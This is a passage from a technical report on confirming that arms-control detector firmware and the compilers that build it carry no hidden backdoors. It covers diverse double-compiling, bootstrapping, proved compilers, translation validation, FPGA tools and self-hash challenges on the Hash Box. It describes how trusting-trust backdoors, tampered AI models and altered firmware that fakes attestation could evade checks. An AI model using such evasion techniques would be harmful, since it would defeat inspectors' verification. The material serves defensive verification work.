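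Treaty partners have to read the parent compiler's source code as well. Suppose an attacker puts a trusting-trust attack in the source code of version 2 of a compiler and leaves the source code of version 3 clean. In a DDC test of version 3, sP is the source code of version 2, so stage1 contains the backdoor and inserts it into stage2. The test passes, and only someone who reads the source code of version 2 will find the backdoor. A compiler that is its own parent has no separate parent source code in which to hide a backdoor, and it halves the reading, so treaty partners have good reason to choose one.

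Compromised hardware or a compromised operating system could also invalidate the test. For example, the operating system could give the comparison program a clean copy of cA while running a corrupted one. The testers can guard against this by removing the disk and reading it on another computer. Repeating the whole test on different hardware makes it less likely that the same flaw affects every result.

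Wheeler thinks DDC could in principle be extended to chips, but testers would need a way to decide whether two chips are the same. That comparison would be hard because real chips have small, harmless defects, and their designers often lack the full layout because suppliers keep parts of it secret. A DDC test of the detector's compiler does not examine the detector's own processor.

### A test for two states

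In an inspection, both sides have to accept the result, and either may want to cheat. The test could run as follows.

1. The host hands over cA, sA, sP and the build instructions, and announces a hash of each. It can no longer substitute a different compiler.
2. Each side chooses its own cT and keeps the choice secret.
3. Each side repeats the original build and then carries out DDC on its own computers.
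4. The two sides exchange commitments to their stage2 hashes and then reveal the hashes, as in the joint rebuild of the detector's program.
5. Each side names its cT, and the other side repeats the test with it.

The order of the first two steps protects the inspector. Wheeler points out that a defender can choose the trusted compiler after the attack has taken place. To defeat the check, the host would have to put the same hidden code, in advance, into every compiler the inspector might choose.

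The host also has reason to check any compiler the inspector proposes, because a corrupted compiler could make the detector leak the secret spectrum. In that check the roles reverse, and the inspector announces the hash first.

The stage1 hashes will normally differ between the two sides, and there is no need to compare them. The stage2 hashes should be the same.

| Inspector's stage2 | Host's stage2 | Likely explanation |
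|---|---|---|
| Matches cA | Matches cA | cA corresponds to its source code, unless both trusted compilers contain the same hidden code as cA |
| Differs from cA | Same as the inspector's | cA is corrupt, or the record of how someone built it is wrong |
| Differs from cA | Matches cA | The inspector's cT has a fault, or the host's cT contains the same backdoor as cA, or the host did not do the test |
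| Matches cA | Differs from cA | The host's cT has a fault, or the host wants to avoid using this compiler |
| Differs from cA | Differs from both | The build depends on something that nobody has controlled |

As in the joint rebuild, the inspector should rely mainly on their own result. If the two results disagree, repeating the test with the other side's compiler should show which is wrong.

A surprise mismatch during an inspection would be hard to handle, as the experience with tcc and GCC suggests. The two sides should rehearse with well-known compilers before the agreement takes effect, and correct the source code until those compilers all give the same result. The inspector can hold back at least one compiler for the real test. This works only if there are enough compilers to choose from. If sP uses unusual extensions to C that only two or three other compilers support, the host can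 guess what the inspector will use, so treaty partners should prefer a compiler written in plain, standard C.

### Cross-compilers

The detector's cross-compiler produces code only for the detector's microcontroller, so it cannot be its own parent. Its parent is the PC's ordinary compiler. For DDC, sP is the ordinary compiler's source code and sA is the cross-compiler's. The testers compile sP with cT, use the resulting compiler to compile sA, and compare the output with cA. They need the exact version, settings and source code of the ordinary compiler, which a chip manufacturer may not have recorded.

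There is a shorter route if the inspector cares only about the detector's firmware. The main proof does not require cA to be a compiler, so testers can put the firmware in its place:

stage1 = c(source code of the cross-compiler, cT)

stage2 = c(source code of the firmware, stage1)

If stage2 is identical to the firmware that the host delivered, the firmware corresponds to its source code, whichever copy of the cross-compiler the host used. Two sides that trust different compilers will get different cross-compilers but should get the same firmware. Nobody needs the source code of the PC's ordinary compiler. However, the inspector has to repeat the test for each new version of the firmware, whereas one verified cross-compiler can be used for many versions.

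On either route, the testers should also build the microcontroller's assembler, linker and libraries from source code. Otherwise a backdoor in a ready-made part, such as the division routine, would go into both copies of the firmware.

Rounding can cause false alarms. The limit of 1.2 on D has no exact binary form, so the cross-compiler has to round it. If it uses the PC's own arithmetic to do this, two copies of the cross-compiler, built from the same source by trusted compilers that handle high-precision numbers differently, could produce firmware that differs in one bit. A cross-compiler that rounds with its own whole-number routines avoids the problem.

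### Compilers written by AI agents

Until February 2026, a new independent compiler was so expensive that testers had to choose among existing ones. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a C compiler that 16 AI agents wrote in two weeks, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust. It can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. An experienced compiler developer who reviewed the code was generally impressed, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026).

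Its weaknesses would matter less in a trusted compiler than in ordinary use. Even with every optimisation enabled, it produces slower code than GCC does with none, but cT only has to compile one program. Carlini also reports that it fails on some projects. If it mistranslated sP, the likely result would be an error message or a mismatch, which would waste the testers' time but not hide a backdoor.

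The main attraction for an inspector is that the inspector could have a compiler written after the host has announced the hash of cA, so the host could not have tampered with that compiler in advance. Twenty thousand dollars is a trivial sum for a state, and the cost has probably fallen as stronger models have appeared.

However, it would not be fully independent. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, since the agents' own versions were still unreliable. If those tools were corrupt, they could add the same hidden code to stage2 as to cA. An inspector would have to replace both tools or include them in the test.

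The agents also used GCC to find errors. A test program compiled most of the Linux kernel with GCC and the remaining files with the new compiler, then checked whether the kernel worked. This may have led the new compiler to follow GCC on points that the C standard leaves open. The test is unlikely to pass on a backdoor, because a compiler can produce a working kernel without copying any code hidden in GCC.

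A common weakness could also come from the model. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but the model had probably learned from the source code of existing compilers. Two compilers written by the same model may well contain the same mistakes. Human programmers have a similar problem. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. Wheeler argues that this result does not undermine DDC, because two compilers will not insert the same self-copying backdoor by accident. His argument applies equally to compilers written by AI.

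It does not cover deliberate tampering with the model. Someone who controlled the model could make it write a backdoor into any compiler it produced. To escape detection by DDC, however, that backdoor would have to reproduce the hidden code in cA bit for bit, so the attacker would need to control both the model and cA. The backdoor would also appear in the new compiler's source code, where reviewers could find it, although it could be hard to spot in 100,000 lines. A compiler that supported only the C features sP uses could be much shorter.

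On balance, AI-written compilers are a cheap and useful source of diversity, provided that the two sides use different models and the host had no part in making the inspector's. They work best alongside a compiler that people wrote long before cA. An AI-written compiler still needs an existing compiler to turn its source code into an executable. Carlini's needs the Rust compiler, a large program that is itself written mostly in Rust.

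## Building a compiler from a small readable start, or proving it correct

Every compiler in the DDC tests, including the trusted one, began as an executable that an earlier compiler had produced. Bootstrapping removes this dependence on earlier compilers by building a compiler up from a program so short that people can check every byte. Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a compiler, or one particular executable, does what its source code specifies. Treaty partners can use either method instead of DDC or together with it.

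### A seed of 357 bytes

Developers call the executable at the bottom of such a chain the bootstrap seed. The Linux distribution Guix used to start from about 250 MB of ready-made programs, including a copy of GCC, which Guix's manual calls "next to impossible" even to inspect. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, Janneke Nieuwenhuizen (2023) announced that more than 22,000 Guix packages were now built up from a 357-byte program called hex0.

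The hex0 program reads text written as pairs of hexadecimal (base 16) digits, skips comments, and writes one byte for each pair. Its input is therefore machine code that people can read, with an explanation beside each instruction. Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues (2021) give the line `74 14` as an example in *parts.rst*. The 74 means "jump ahead if the last two values compared were equal", and the 14 (20 in decimal) is the number of bytes to jump.

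The source code of hex0 has this form too, so anyone can produce the seed without hex0. Jeremiah Orians, who created the early part of the chain, estimated in *Re: Using hex programs* (2021) that checking the seeds by hand takes about two days, entering them with switches takes two hours, and rebuilding them with two standard Linux tools takes ten seconds. Orians tells users not to trust the supplied copies, partly for self-protection, because nobody has much reason to pressure the author of a seed if people would notice a change to it almost at once.

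The quick method uses the two Linux tools, but a sceptic can do the conversion with almost any other tool. Frans Faase, in *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, describes doing it in Brainfuck, a joke programming language with only eight commands, and getting the identical file. An attacker would have had to corrupt all these methods in the same way.

### From the seed to GCC

The live-bootstrap project automates the whole build, from hex0 to a modern Linux system. Askayo and colleagues list these main steps for 32-bit PC processors.

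| Program | What it does | What builds it |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes | The seed |
| hex1 | Adds one-letter labels for places in the code | hex0 |
| hex2 | Allows labels of any length | hex1 |
| M0 | Assembler that lets people use names for instructions | hex2 |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a small part of C | M0 |
| M2-Planet | Compiles a larger part of C | cc_x86 |
| Mes | Runs MesCC, a C compiler in the language Scheme | M2-Planet |
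| tcc 0.9.26, then 0.9.27 | Compiles nearly all of standard C | MesCC, then tcc itself |
| GCC 4.0.4 | First full-scale compiler | tcc |
| GCC 4.7.4 | Last GCC in plain C; also compiles C++ | GCC 4.0.4 |
| GCC 10.4.0 | Last GCC that version 4.7 can build | GCC 4.7.4 |
| GCC 13.1.0 | End of the chain | GCC 10.4.0 |

The early steps mostly save the programmer from counting bytes by hand. In hex0, anyone who inserts an instruction has to recalculate every jump that crosses it. In hex2, the programmer writes `74 !loop_options_done` and the tool calculates the distance. Once M0 is available, it is practical to write a compiler for a small subset of C, and people can then write most of the remaining programs in C.

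The full list has about 160 entries up to GCC 13.1.0, and the first GCC comes roughly halfway. Most entries aren't compilers, because building GCC also takes a shell, Perl, Python and many other tools. The source archives of these tools often include files that another program generated. Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux (2021), in *live-bootstrap*, rule out such files along with ready-made executables, because nobody can properly review them. This makes some programs awkward to build. Perl, for example, needs Perl to generate some of its own files, so the developers start with the oldest version of Perl 5, rewrite two of its scripts in another language, and work up through seven versions. They need eight versions for Python.

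The computing takes little time by comparison. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025), Štikonas says the chain generally reaches its first GCC in about 30 minutes on a Linux PC. For one RISC-V board with very slow memory, he guessed a week and a half, mainly because of Mes.

The chain works today, but few people maintain it. Nieuwenhuizen (2025) counts 53 changes by four people in a year in *GNU Mes 0.27.1 released*. According to Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), the next version was in preparation in June 2026, and one contributor was trying to build a chain without 32-bit programs, which some newer systems can't run. In August, Zakaria's *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel* (2026) reported a chain from the same seed to Clang 22.1.8, a current compiler. Zakaria had left the project unfinished in 2024 and got an AI model to complete it. The result compiled two widely used C++ libraries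 without changes, and all 236 tests passed.

The inspector also needs a cross-compiler for the yes-or-no detector's processor. *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping*, from StageX, a project that builds developer tools from source, shows how to get one. It starts from a 181-byte version of hex0, follows live-bootstrap to GCC 13.1.0, and uses GCC to build cross-compilers for two other processor families. The chain continues to the Rust compiler, so an inspector could compile Carlini's AI-written C compiler without relying on a prebuilt Rust compiler.

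For a program as small as the detector's, the two sides could perhaps stop at M2-Planet, which comes after about ten entries and can produce code for six types of processor. The detector would have to use one of these processors, and its programmers would have to keep to simple C and whole-number arithmetic. The firmware would be slow, but comparing 1,024 channels doesn't take much computation.

### What the chain still rests on

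An inspector who starts from a 357-byte seed also trusts any other ready-made programs that the build uses. In 2023 Guix still used one of about 25 MiB, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed, to run the first builds. A Guix user, Stefan, counted seven ready-made executables at the start of the process, including a shell. Zakaria's build produces an audit report of every outside program it runs, which lists only the seed and the host computer's Bash shell. Treaty partners should require the same kind of list, since one forgotten tool could reintroduce a backdoor.

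All of these programs also run under a kernel, the core of an operating system, which could alter files as it loads them. Live-bootstrap deals with this better than Guix does because, by default, it starts the computer with a minimal kernel written in hex0. That kernel runs the build as far as tcc, which compiles Fiwix, a simple clone of an early Linux. Fiwix then runs the build until Linux is ready. Someone still has to prepare the starting disk on another computer, which the developers call an unsolved problem. An inspector could read the disk back on a third computer before using it.

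The processor and the computer's built-in firmware must still be trusted. StageX requires at least two maintainers to build each package on different hardware, including processors from different makers, and to compare hashes. This is a sensible precaution against a corrupt processor, but StageX goes too far in claiming that identical results on different machines leave no room for a compiler backdoor. As in the joint rebuild, a corrupt compiler that all the maintainers shared would go unnoticed. The comparison is convincing only because they start from a seed that people can read.

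The largest remaining assumption is that the source code contains no backdoor. Bootstrapping guarantees that each executable comes from its source, but a backdoor in the source of any program in the chain could pass into the programs built after it. GCC alone has millions of lines, and no inspection agency will read them all. The age of the early compilers offers some protection, as it does in DDC. Reviewers should concentrate on the parts that exist only for bootstrapping, such as the 27 patches that make tcc compilable with MesCC, because far fewer people have looked at them.

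### Compilers with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues began developing in France in the 2000s. They proved it correct with Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. The main theorem concerns a source program S and the assembly code C that CompCert produces from it:

If S has no undefined behaviour, every possible behaviour of C is a behaviour that the C language allows for S.

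"Behaviour" here means the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes. For the detector, that would cover the counts it reads and the light it turns on. It doesn't cover how long the program takes, so a host worried that timing could leak the secret spectrum would need to check that separately.

The condition about undefined behaviour excludes Åkesson's contest entry from CompCert's theorem. C does not define the result when a program breaks certain rules, and the entry breaks one of them by reading an 8-byte number as a 4-byte one.

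Testing suggests the proof is worth having. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah generated random C programs and compared how different compilers translated them. They found errors in every compiler they tried, including CompCert, but CompCert's wrong translations came from parts the proof didn't cover. Those parts have since shrunk, but the proof still extends only to assembly code, so an ordinary assembler and linker have to produce the executable.

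A trusting-trust attack could also compromise CompCert through the OCaml compiler used to build it, which the proof does not cover. Rocq translates CompCert into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler then builds the executable. If that compiler is corrupt, the CompCert executable may not behave as proved. OCaml's compiler is written in OCaml, so it poses the same problem as GCC. In 2022, Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer wrote a separate implementation of OCaml and used DDC to show that the executable supplied with version 4.07 had no such backdoor.

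CakeML closes this gap. It is a compiler for a dialect of ML, a family of languages that includes OCaml, and its proof reaches the compiler's own machine code:

1. The developers define the compiler as a mathematical function inside a proof assistant, HOL4. They prove that its output always behaves as the source program says, except that it may stop early if memory runs out.
2. They produce a version of the compiler in the CakeML language and prove that it computes the same function.
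3. They apply the function to that version inside HOL4. Each step of the calculation is a logical inference, so the result is a theorem that compiling the compiler gives these exact bytes.
4. Combining the three results proves that the bytes are a correct compiler.

No ordinary compiler translates CakeML's source code, so there is no earlier compiler to pass on a backdoor. The remaining assumptions are that HOL4 checks proofs correctly, that the mathematical model of the processor is accurate, and that a small piece of C code and the linker work correctly. HOL4 is itself an executable that an attacker could in principle corrupt. The attacker would have to make it accept a false theorem about one particular set of bytes, and a second proof checker could detect this.

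CakeML would be an awkward choice for the detector. ML programs manage memory automatically, which takes more memory than many small microcontrollers have, and the inspector's reviewers would probably know C better. CompCert is suitable if it supports the detector's processor.

### Proving that one executable matches

A proof that a compiler is correct covers every program it translates, but an inspector only needs to verify one firmware file. Translation validation proves that a particular executable matches its source code, whichever compiler produced it.

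The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its developers had already proved that the C source code met its specification. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein extended the proof to the machine code that an unmodified copy of GCC 4.5.1 had produced from about 9,500 lines of C. The method has four stages:

1. One tool converts each C function into a mathematical description, following the rules of C.
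2. Another tool converts the machine code into a similar description, using a detailed model of the ARM processor.
3. Both descriptions are put into the same form, a graph of the steps each function can take.
4. Automatic solvers try to prove, function by function, that the two graphs give the same result for every input.

If a corrupt compiler had added a date check to the detector's firmware, the fourth stage would fail. The source code turns on the green light only if D is below 1.2, while the machine code also turns it on for one particular date. The two graphs differ on that date, and the solver can report it as a counterexample. The analysts don't need to give the solver any information about backdoors, and they don't need the compiler's source code.

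Translation validation also catches an attack that DDC and bootstrapping miss. A host who knows of a bug in the agreed compiler can write source code that is correct by the rules of C but that the compiler translates wrongly. Scotty Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr demonstrated this in 2015 with sudo, a program that gives authorised users administrator rights. They made a small, innocent-looking change to its source code, which a known bug in version 3.3 of the Clang compiler turned into a backdoor. DDC would pass this compiler because its executable matches its source code, bug included, and a bootstrapped copy would have the same bug. Translation validation detects the wrong translation because it checks the firmware against what the source code means under the rules of C. A proved compiler offers similar protection in the parts that its proof covers.

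The seL4 work had limits that would matter for the detector. It left out assembly-language routines and the instructions that control hardware directly. In the detector, those instructions read the counts and turn on the lights, so analysts would have to check them by hand. There should be few of them if the programmers follow the old laboratory rule of controlling the lights from a single module. The seL4 kernel also does no fractional arithmetic, so the work doesn't show whether the method can handle it. Developers could avoid this difficulty by calculating D in whole numbers, which would also remove the rounding problem in DDC. At GCC's higher optimisation setting, the method could handle most but not all of seL4, so the two sides should agree on modest settings.

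### How AI changes the effort

Proofs of this kind have taken a great deal of work. CompCert's took about six person-years and 100,000 lines. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development, for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C, or roughly half a working day per line.

AI has begun to change this. In 2025, an AI tool called Rango found proofs for 32% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from open-source Rocq projects. That would save an expert some routine work but leave most of the proof to be done. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, published in February 2026, Zoe Paraskevopoulou used Anthropic's Claude Code to prove the correctness of one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. The model wrote the whole proof, about 7,800 lines, in around 96 hours under human guidance. Human experts had needed several months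 to write a 5,300-line proof for a closely related stage.

The comparison makes the AI look somewhat more capable than it was, because the model had the experts' proof as a template. But inspectors would often have a template too, since one detector's firmware is much like another's. AI models have also improved considerably since February.

AI is better suited to writing proofs than to reviewing code, because nobody has to estimate how often the model misses something. A proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so it doesn't matter which model wrote the proof or whether the host supplied it. People still have to read the theorem and its definitions, because a model could prove something that sounds right but is too weak. For example, a proof that the green light comes on whenever D is below 1.2 doesn't rule out the light also coming on when D is 1.2 or higher.

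### Closed compilers and programmable chips

DDC, bootstrapping and a compiler proof all require the compiler's source code, which some manufacturers keep secret. This problem is usually easy to solve for an ordinary microcontroller, because GCC or another open-source compiler supports most common types. It is harder to solve for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips full of general-purpose logic that the user configures as a particular circuit. Designers like FPGAs for detectors because they can process fast signals without a complete processor.

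The user describes the circuit in a hardware description language. A synthesis tool turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic elements and the connections between them. Further tools place each element on the chip, route the connections and write a configuration file, the bitstream. These tools do for a circuit what a compiler does for a program, so a corrupt one could add a hidden switch. They are usually closed-source and can take up tens of gigabytes, and manufacturers rarely document the bitstream format in full.

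Treaty partners have four options:

- They can demand access. The treaty could require the manufacturer to let both sides review and rebuild the tools. A manufacturer in the host's own country may cooperate, but one in a third country has little reason to show its source code to two foreign governments.
- They can use an open toolchain. Yosys and nextpnr, two free programs, cover the steps from circuit description to bitstream for some FPGAs, mainly small ones from Lattice. Volunteers worked out those chips' bitstream formats by experiment. Inspectors can compile these tools with a bootstrapped compiler.
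- They can compare the output functionally, by converting the bitstream back into a netlist and checking that against the design. This is translation validation for circuits, and it doesn't depend on the manufacturer's tools.
- They can avoid the part and use something simpler.

US and British laboratories have worked mainly on functional comparison. In 2016, Brotz and colleagues compared FPGAs with general-purpose processors and custom chips, weighing cost against unneeded functions. *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a joint report from Sandia and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, covers the case where the host supplies the FPGA. Brotz later split the task into comparing the circuit description with the requirements, the netlist with the circuit description, and the bitstream with the netlist. Tools for these and other functional comparisons were often missing.

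Testing the finished chip is a poor substitute. *FPGA Authentication* (Hurd, 2014), a poster from an earlier Sandia project, noted that functional testing of a programmed FPGA can be difficult. Sandia also patented a way to monitor the chip while it runs. *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2019) describes adding a small verifier circuit to the bitstream. The FPGA and an external device use a shared key to generate sequences that match as long as the FPGA has its approved configuration. The inspector never has to read out the configuration, which may suit a host with secrets to protect. But the method only detects departures from the approved bitstream, so the sequences would still match if the manufacturer's tools had put a hidden switch in that bitstream.

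Even a perfect comparison of the bitstream does not verify the chip itself. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* separates the user's design from the manufacturer's silicon and covers only the design, since checking the silicon is as hard as checking any other chip.

That is an argument for avoiding FPGAs where possible. In *Designing Minimum-Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, Karpius and Williams of Los Alamos criticised earlier measurement systems for treating authentication as an afterthought and proposed hardware that does as little as possible. Kütt and Glaser's detector with a 6502 processor follows the same principle. The yes-or-no detector only has to count pulses and do some arithmetic, so it probably doesn't need an FPGA.

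### Choosing a method

None of these methods replaces reviewing the detector's own source code. They differ in how much work they take and in what else they leave unverified.

| Method | Effort | Main assumptions | Detects or prevents | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC | Two compilations, plus time to explain any mismatch | The second compiler has no matching backdoor; the compiler's source code is available | Hidden code in the compiler's executable | Backdoors and defects in the compiler's source code |
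| Bootstrapping | Hours of computing, but a vast amount of source code to review | Honest processor, and honest source code at about 160 steps | Hidden code inherited from earlier compilers | Backdoors and defects in any of that source code |
| Proved compiler | Years to develop, little to use | Sound proof checker and processor model; honest tools for the unproved parts | Wrong translation, whether accidental or deliberate | Errors in the unproved parts; for CompCert, a corrupt OCaml compiler |
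| Translation validation | Largely automatic for small programs once the tools exist | Sound solvers and processor model | Any mismatch between this executable and its source code | Code that the tools can't handle, such as direct control of hardware |

DDC is the better choice if the host insists on a particular compiler, because it tests that compiler's existing executable. Bootstrapping makes more sense if the two sides are free to choose a compiler and neither trusts any executable the other proposes. A bootstrapped GCC also works well as the trusted compiler for DDC, because both sides can inspect how it was built.

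For the detector, translation validation is the most attractive of the four if the tools support its processor. It checks the file that will go into the device, and it works even if the compiler is closed-source, defective or corrupt. The firmware should be much smaller than seL4, and AI can now do much of the proof work that the tools leave unfinished. If the tools aren't ready in time, DDC on the firmware with a bootstrapped compiler is a good second choice, but someone should then check that the detector's source code doesn't trigger any of the compiler's known defects.

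## Confirming which firmware is in the device

Once the two sides have agreed on a golden copy of the yes-or-no detector's firmware, the inspector has to check whether the detector holds it. Getting a true copy of the device's memory is harder than comparing it with the golden copy, because the host may have had the device last, and the firmware in doubt would itself compute any hash the device reports.

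Inspectors have four main methods, which make different demands on the host.

| Method | What the host has to accept | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the memory with the inspector's own equipment | The inspector opens the device and connects electronics to it | A doctored chip returns false contents; someone changes the memory afterwards |
| Have the device hash its own firmware | Very little, perhaps a few switches and a display | Altered firmware produces the correct hash |
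| Load fresh firmware just before use | The inspector's file goes into a device that will measure secrets | Old code survives the loading; the hardware distorts the result |
| Take randomly chosen units away | The host gives up some units for good | The unit in use differs from the units in the laboratory |

### Reading the memory

Many devices store their firmware in a separate flash memory chip, which keeps its contents without power. An engineer can remove the chip and read it with a tool called a programmer. NCC Group's *Bypassing software update package encryption* describes how the security company did this with a Lexmark printer. Lexmark encrypts the update files it gives customers, but the chip held the firmware unencrypted.

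This method bypasses the detector's processor, so a hidden switch in the firmware cannot interfere with the reading. But the host has to let the inspector take the device apart, and will probably want to certify it again after reassembly. The host may also worry that the programmer could write to the chip as well as read it. Both sides could read the chip in turn, each with its own programmer, and compare the results. They should do this before the detector measures a warhead, because the chip may hold secrets afterwards.

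Small microcontrollers often have their program memory on the same chip as the processor, so the inspector can't remove the memory and has to read it through a debug port, a set of contacts that engineers use for programming and testing. The data pass through the microcontroller's own circuits, so a doctored microcontroller could output the golden copy while running different firmware.

The software that reads the firmware needs checking too. Sandia's engineers faced this problem with the second version of the Trusted Radiation Identification System, which Hamel and colleagues date to 2011. They wanted the system's hash to cover the configuration of a programmable logic chip. Commercial tools could read the configuration but were too difficult to authenticate, so the engineers wrote their own program. It sends the chip a 9-bit address, receives 304 bits, and repeats this until it has the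 whole configuration. It also has to account for the layout of the data, which varies from address to address.

### Taking units away

In a laboratory at home, the inspector can read a unit's memory by any method, even one that destroys the unit. Tolk says such tests are often destructive and the sample never goes back into service. Guidance from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) calls random selection one of the easiest authentication tools to implement. Sacrificing a memory chip costs less than sacrificing a whole detector, and the guidance suggests applying random selection to parts such as memory units as well as to hardware modules.

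The protection depends on the number of copies. The host succeeds if the inspector uses an altered copy and takes home only clean ones. With ten copies, of which the inspector uses one and takes one home, altering a single copy gives the host a 10% chance of success. Altering five raises the chance to 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the inspector takes three copies home, the host does best by altering two, and the chance falls to 13%.

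Taking more samples cannot by itself push the host's best chance below 10%, because the host can always alter just one copy. Lowering it further takes more copies. With 100 copies, of which the inspector takes ten home, it falls to about 4%. Making that many copies would be prohibitively expensive for a sophisticated radiation detector, but affordable for a device that costs $100.

MacArthur and colleagues point out that both sides also have to keep the copies secure. The host guards them between certification and the inspection. After selection, the inspector has to guard the copy in use until the inspection and the sample until it reaches home. They warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive if taken to extremes, and that its practicalities are not well understood.

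Tolk adds that the inspector cannot take a system away once it has measured a sensitive item, a restriction that is hard to get around. The inspector therefore has to leave behind the detector they would most like to dismantle.

### The Hash Box

Designers have tried to combine several of these methods in the Hash Box, a cheap device from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and PNNL. It began as a way to protect photographs. Inspectors may want to photograph seals in a weapons facility, and the host will want to review the pictures before releasing them. *Review and Redaction-Tolerant Image Verification Using Cryptographic Methods* (Hughes, 2021) proposed hashing each picture as the inspectors take it. The inspectors leave with only the hashes and later use them to check that the host has released the original pictures.

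Hughes built a prototype from a camera and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and suggested that the inspector provide the computer that calculates the hashes and the host provide the camera and the memory card that the inspector takes home. The card might hold only 256 kB, too little for a photograph, so the host would not have to rely on software to keep pictures off it. Each side would randomly choose two of the other's units, one to use and one to test, destroying the second if necessary. Hughes thought purpose-built hardware would be better than a Raspberry Pi, because the Pi's operating system could be hard to authenticate.

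In 2023, *The Hash Box*, by Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, described a simpler design. The prototype used an off-the-shelf microcontroller development board, and PNNL was building a custom board for the next version. The box costs on the order of $100 and has a 48 MHz microcontroller with 128 kB of program memory and 32 kB of data memory. The designers chose a modest chip because it leaves an attacker less room for extra functions than a general-purpose computer would. The microcontroller drives the display directly, so there is no separate display controller to check.

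After a reset, the firmware looks for an SD card, computes the SHA-256 hash of each file on it, and sorts the hashes in numerical order. It then hashes the sorted list and displays the 32-byte result, four bytes at a time. If the host withholds a picture, the host gives the inspector that picture's hash so the inspector can still recompute the final result. In a test, the designers added a red circle to a jacket lapel in one photograph, and the result no longer matched.

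After the inspection, the side that did not supply the box can keep it and take it apart. This is straightforward if the inspector supplied it, because the box stays with the host. If the host supplied it, the inspector leaves with a box that has processed pictures the host has not yet reviewed, and an altered box might have stored some of what those pictures show.

Hughes and colleagues also plan to have the box check itself. If someone resets it with no SD card in the slot, it will hash its own program memory and display that hash instead.

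### Challenge numbers

A self-hash of this kind proves nothing on its own. The agreed firmware is fixed, so everyone knows the correct hash in advance. Altered firmware can store the 32-byte hash and display it whenever someone asks for a self-check, without hashing anything.

To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues intend to add 32 switches to the box. The check would work as follows.

1. The inspector sets each switch on or off, which produces one of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) challenge numbers.
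2. The box puts the four bytes of the challenge number in front of its firmware and hashes the two together.
3. The inspector does the same calculation on a separate computer, with the golden copy in place of the box's memory.
4. The inspector compares the two hashes.

Each challenge number gives a different hash, so altered firmware can no longer pass the check with one stored answer. Storing every answer would take 2³² × 32 bytes, or about 137 GB, which is roughly a million times the size of the program memory. The firmware occupies about a quarter of that memory, leaving 96 kB free. If the host filled that free space with answers, it could store 3,072, and a random challenge would match one of them about once in 1.4 million attempts.

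The challenge number should come before the firmware in the SHA-256 input, so that the box has to go through the whole firmware every time. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, carrying forward a 32-byte intermediate result. If the challenge came after the firmware, an altered box could store the intermediate result for the clean firmware and finish the calculation from there for any challenge.

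The inspector also has to choose the challenge unpredictably, for instance by tossing a coin for each switch. People tend to choose neat patterns, and a host could store the answers to a few thousand of those.

A table of 137 GB is enormous for a microcontroller, but it would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and a modern graphics card could probably compute it in less than an hour. The inspector therefore has to make sure that the box contains no hidden storage. Adding switches would be a cheap improvement, since each one doubles the size of the table. The table would take up 35 TB with 40 switches and about 590 million TB with 64.

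### A clean copy in the spare memory

The challenge shows that the box has access to the agreed firmware, but not that the box is running it. The firmware takes up about 32 kB, so the 96 kB of free memory could hold a clean copy alongside an altered program. Whatever challenge the inspector set on the switches, the altered program would hash the clean copy and display the correct answer. *Attestation Waves* (2021) describes this as the usual attack on such checks.

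Hashing all 128 kB would not help if the rest of the memory is blank. Blank flash memory normally reads as all ones, so the altered program can feed ones into the hash without storing them.

Hughes and colleagues therefore want to study filling the unused memory with pseudorandom numbers. The golden copy would consist of 32 kB of firmware and 96 kB of filling, and the hash would cover both. A host that wanted to store a second program would have to overwrite some of the filling, and the box would lack the data it needed to compute the correct answer.

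Pseudorandom filling is less secure than truly random filling because it can be regenerated from a formula and a short starting value, the seed. If the host knows both, the box can regenerate the filling during the check instead of storing it, which frees almost all of the 96 kB.

The inspector could supply random filling, but the host would then have to accept 96 kB of unexplained data in the device. MacArthur and colleagues expect each side to forbid the other from adding "black boxes", or elements that are not fully transparent. Instead, each side could generate 96 kB of random data, and the two could exchange commitments before revealing it, as in the joint rebuild. They would then combine the two sets bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they are the same. The result is random if at least one side's data are random, so neither side can hide a program in it.

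Even with random filling, a hidden switch might pass the hash check. It could store the few original bytes it replaced and an instruction to substitute them during the hash, instead of a complete clean copy of the firmware. That might take a few hundred bytes, which the host could free by compressing part of the original program, since machine code is usually repetitive. Compressing 32 kB by 5% would free 1.6 kB. The box could expand the compressed part in its data memory, which is almost empty when there is no SD card to process.

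Researchers have recognised this difficulty. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) reports that Armknecht and colleagues included memory that cannot be compressed among the conditions for such checks to be provably secure. *Strategic Remote Attestation* (2021) classifies schemes partly by whether they fill the program memory and whether they verify, erase or ignore the data memory. Switching the power off before the check would clear the Hash Box's data memory, but altered firmware could still use it as workspace a moment later.

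### Adding a time limit

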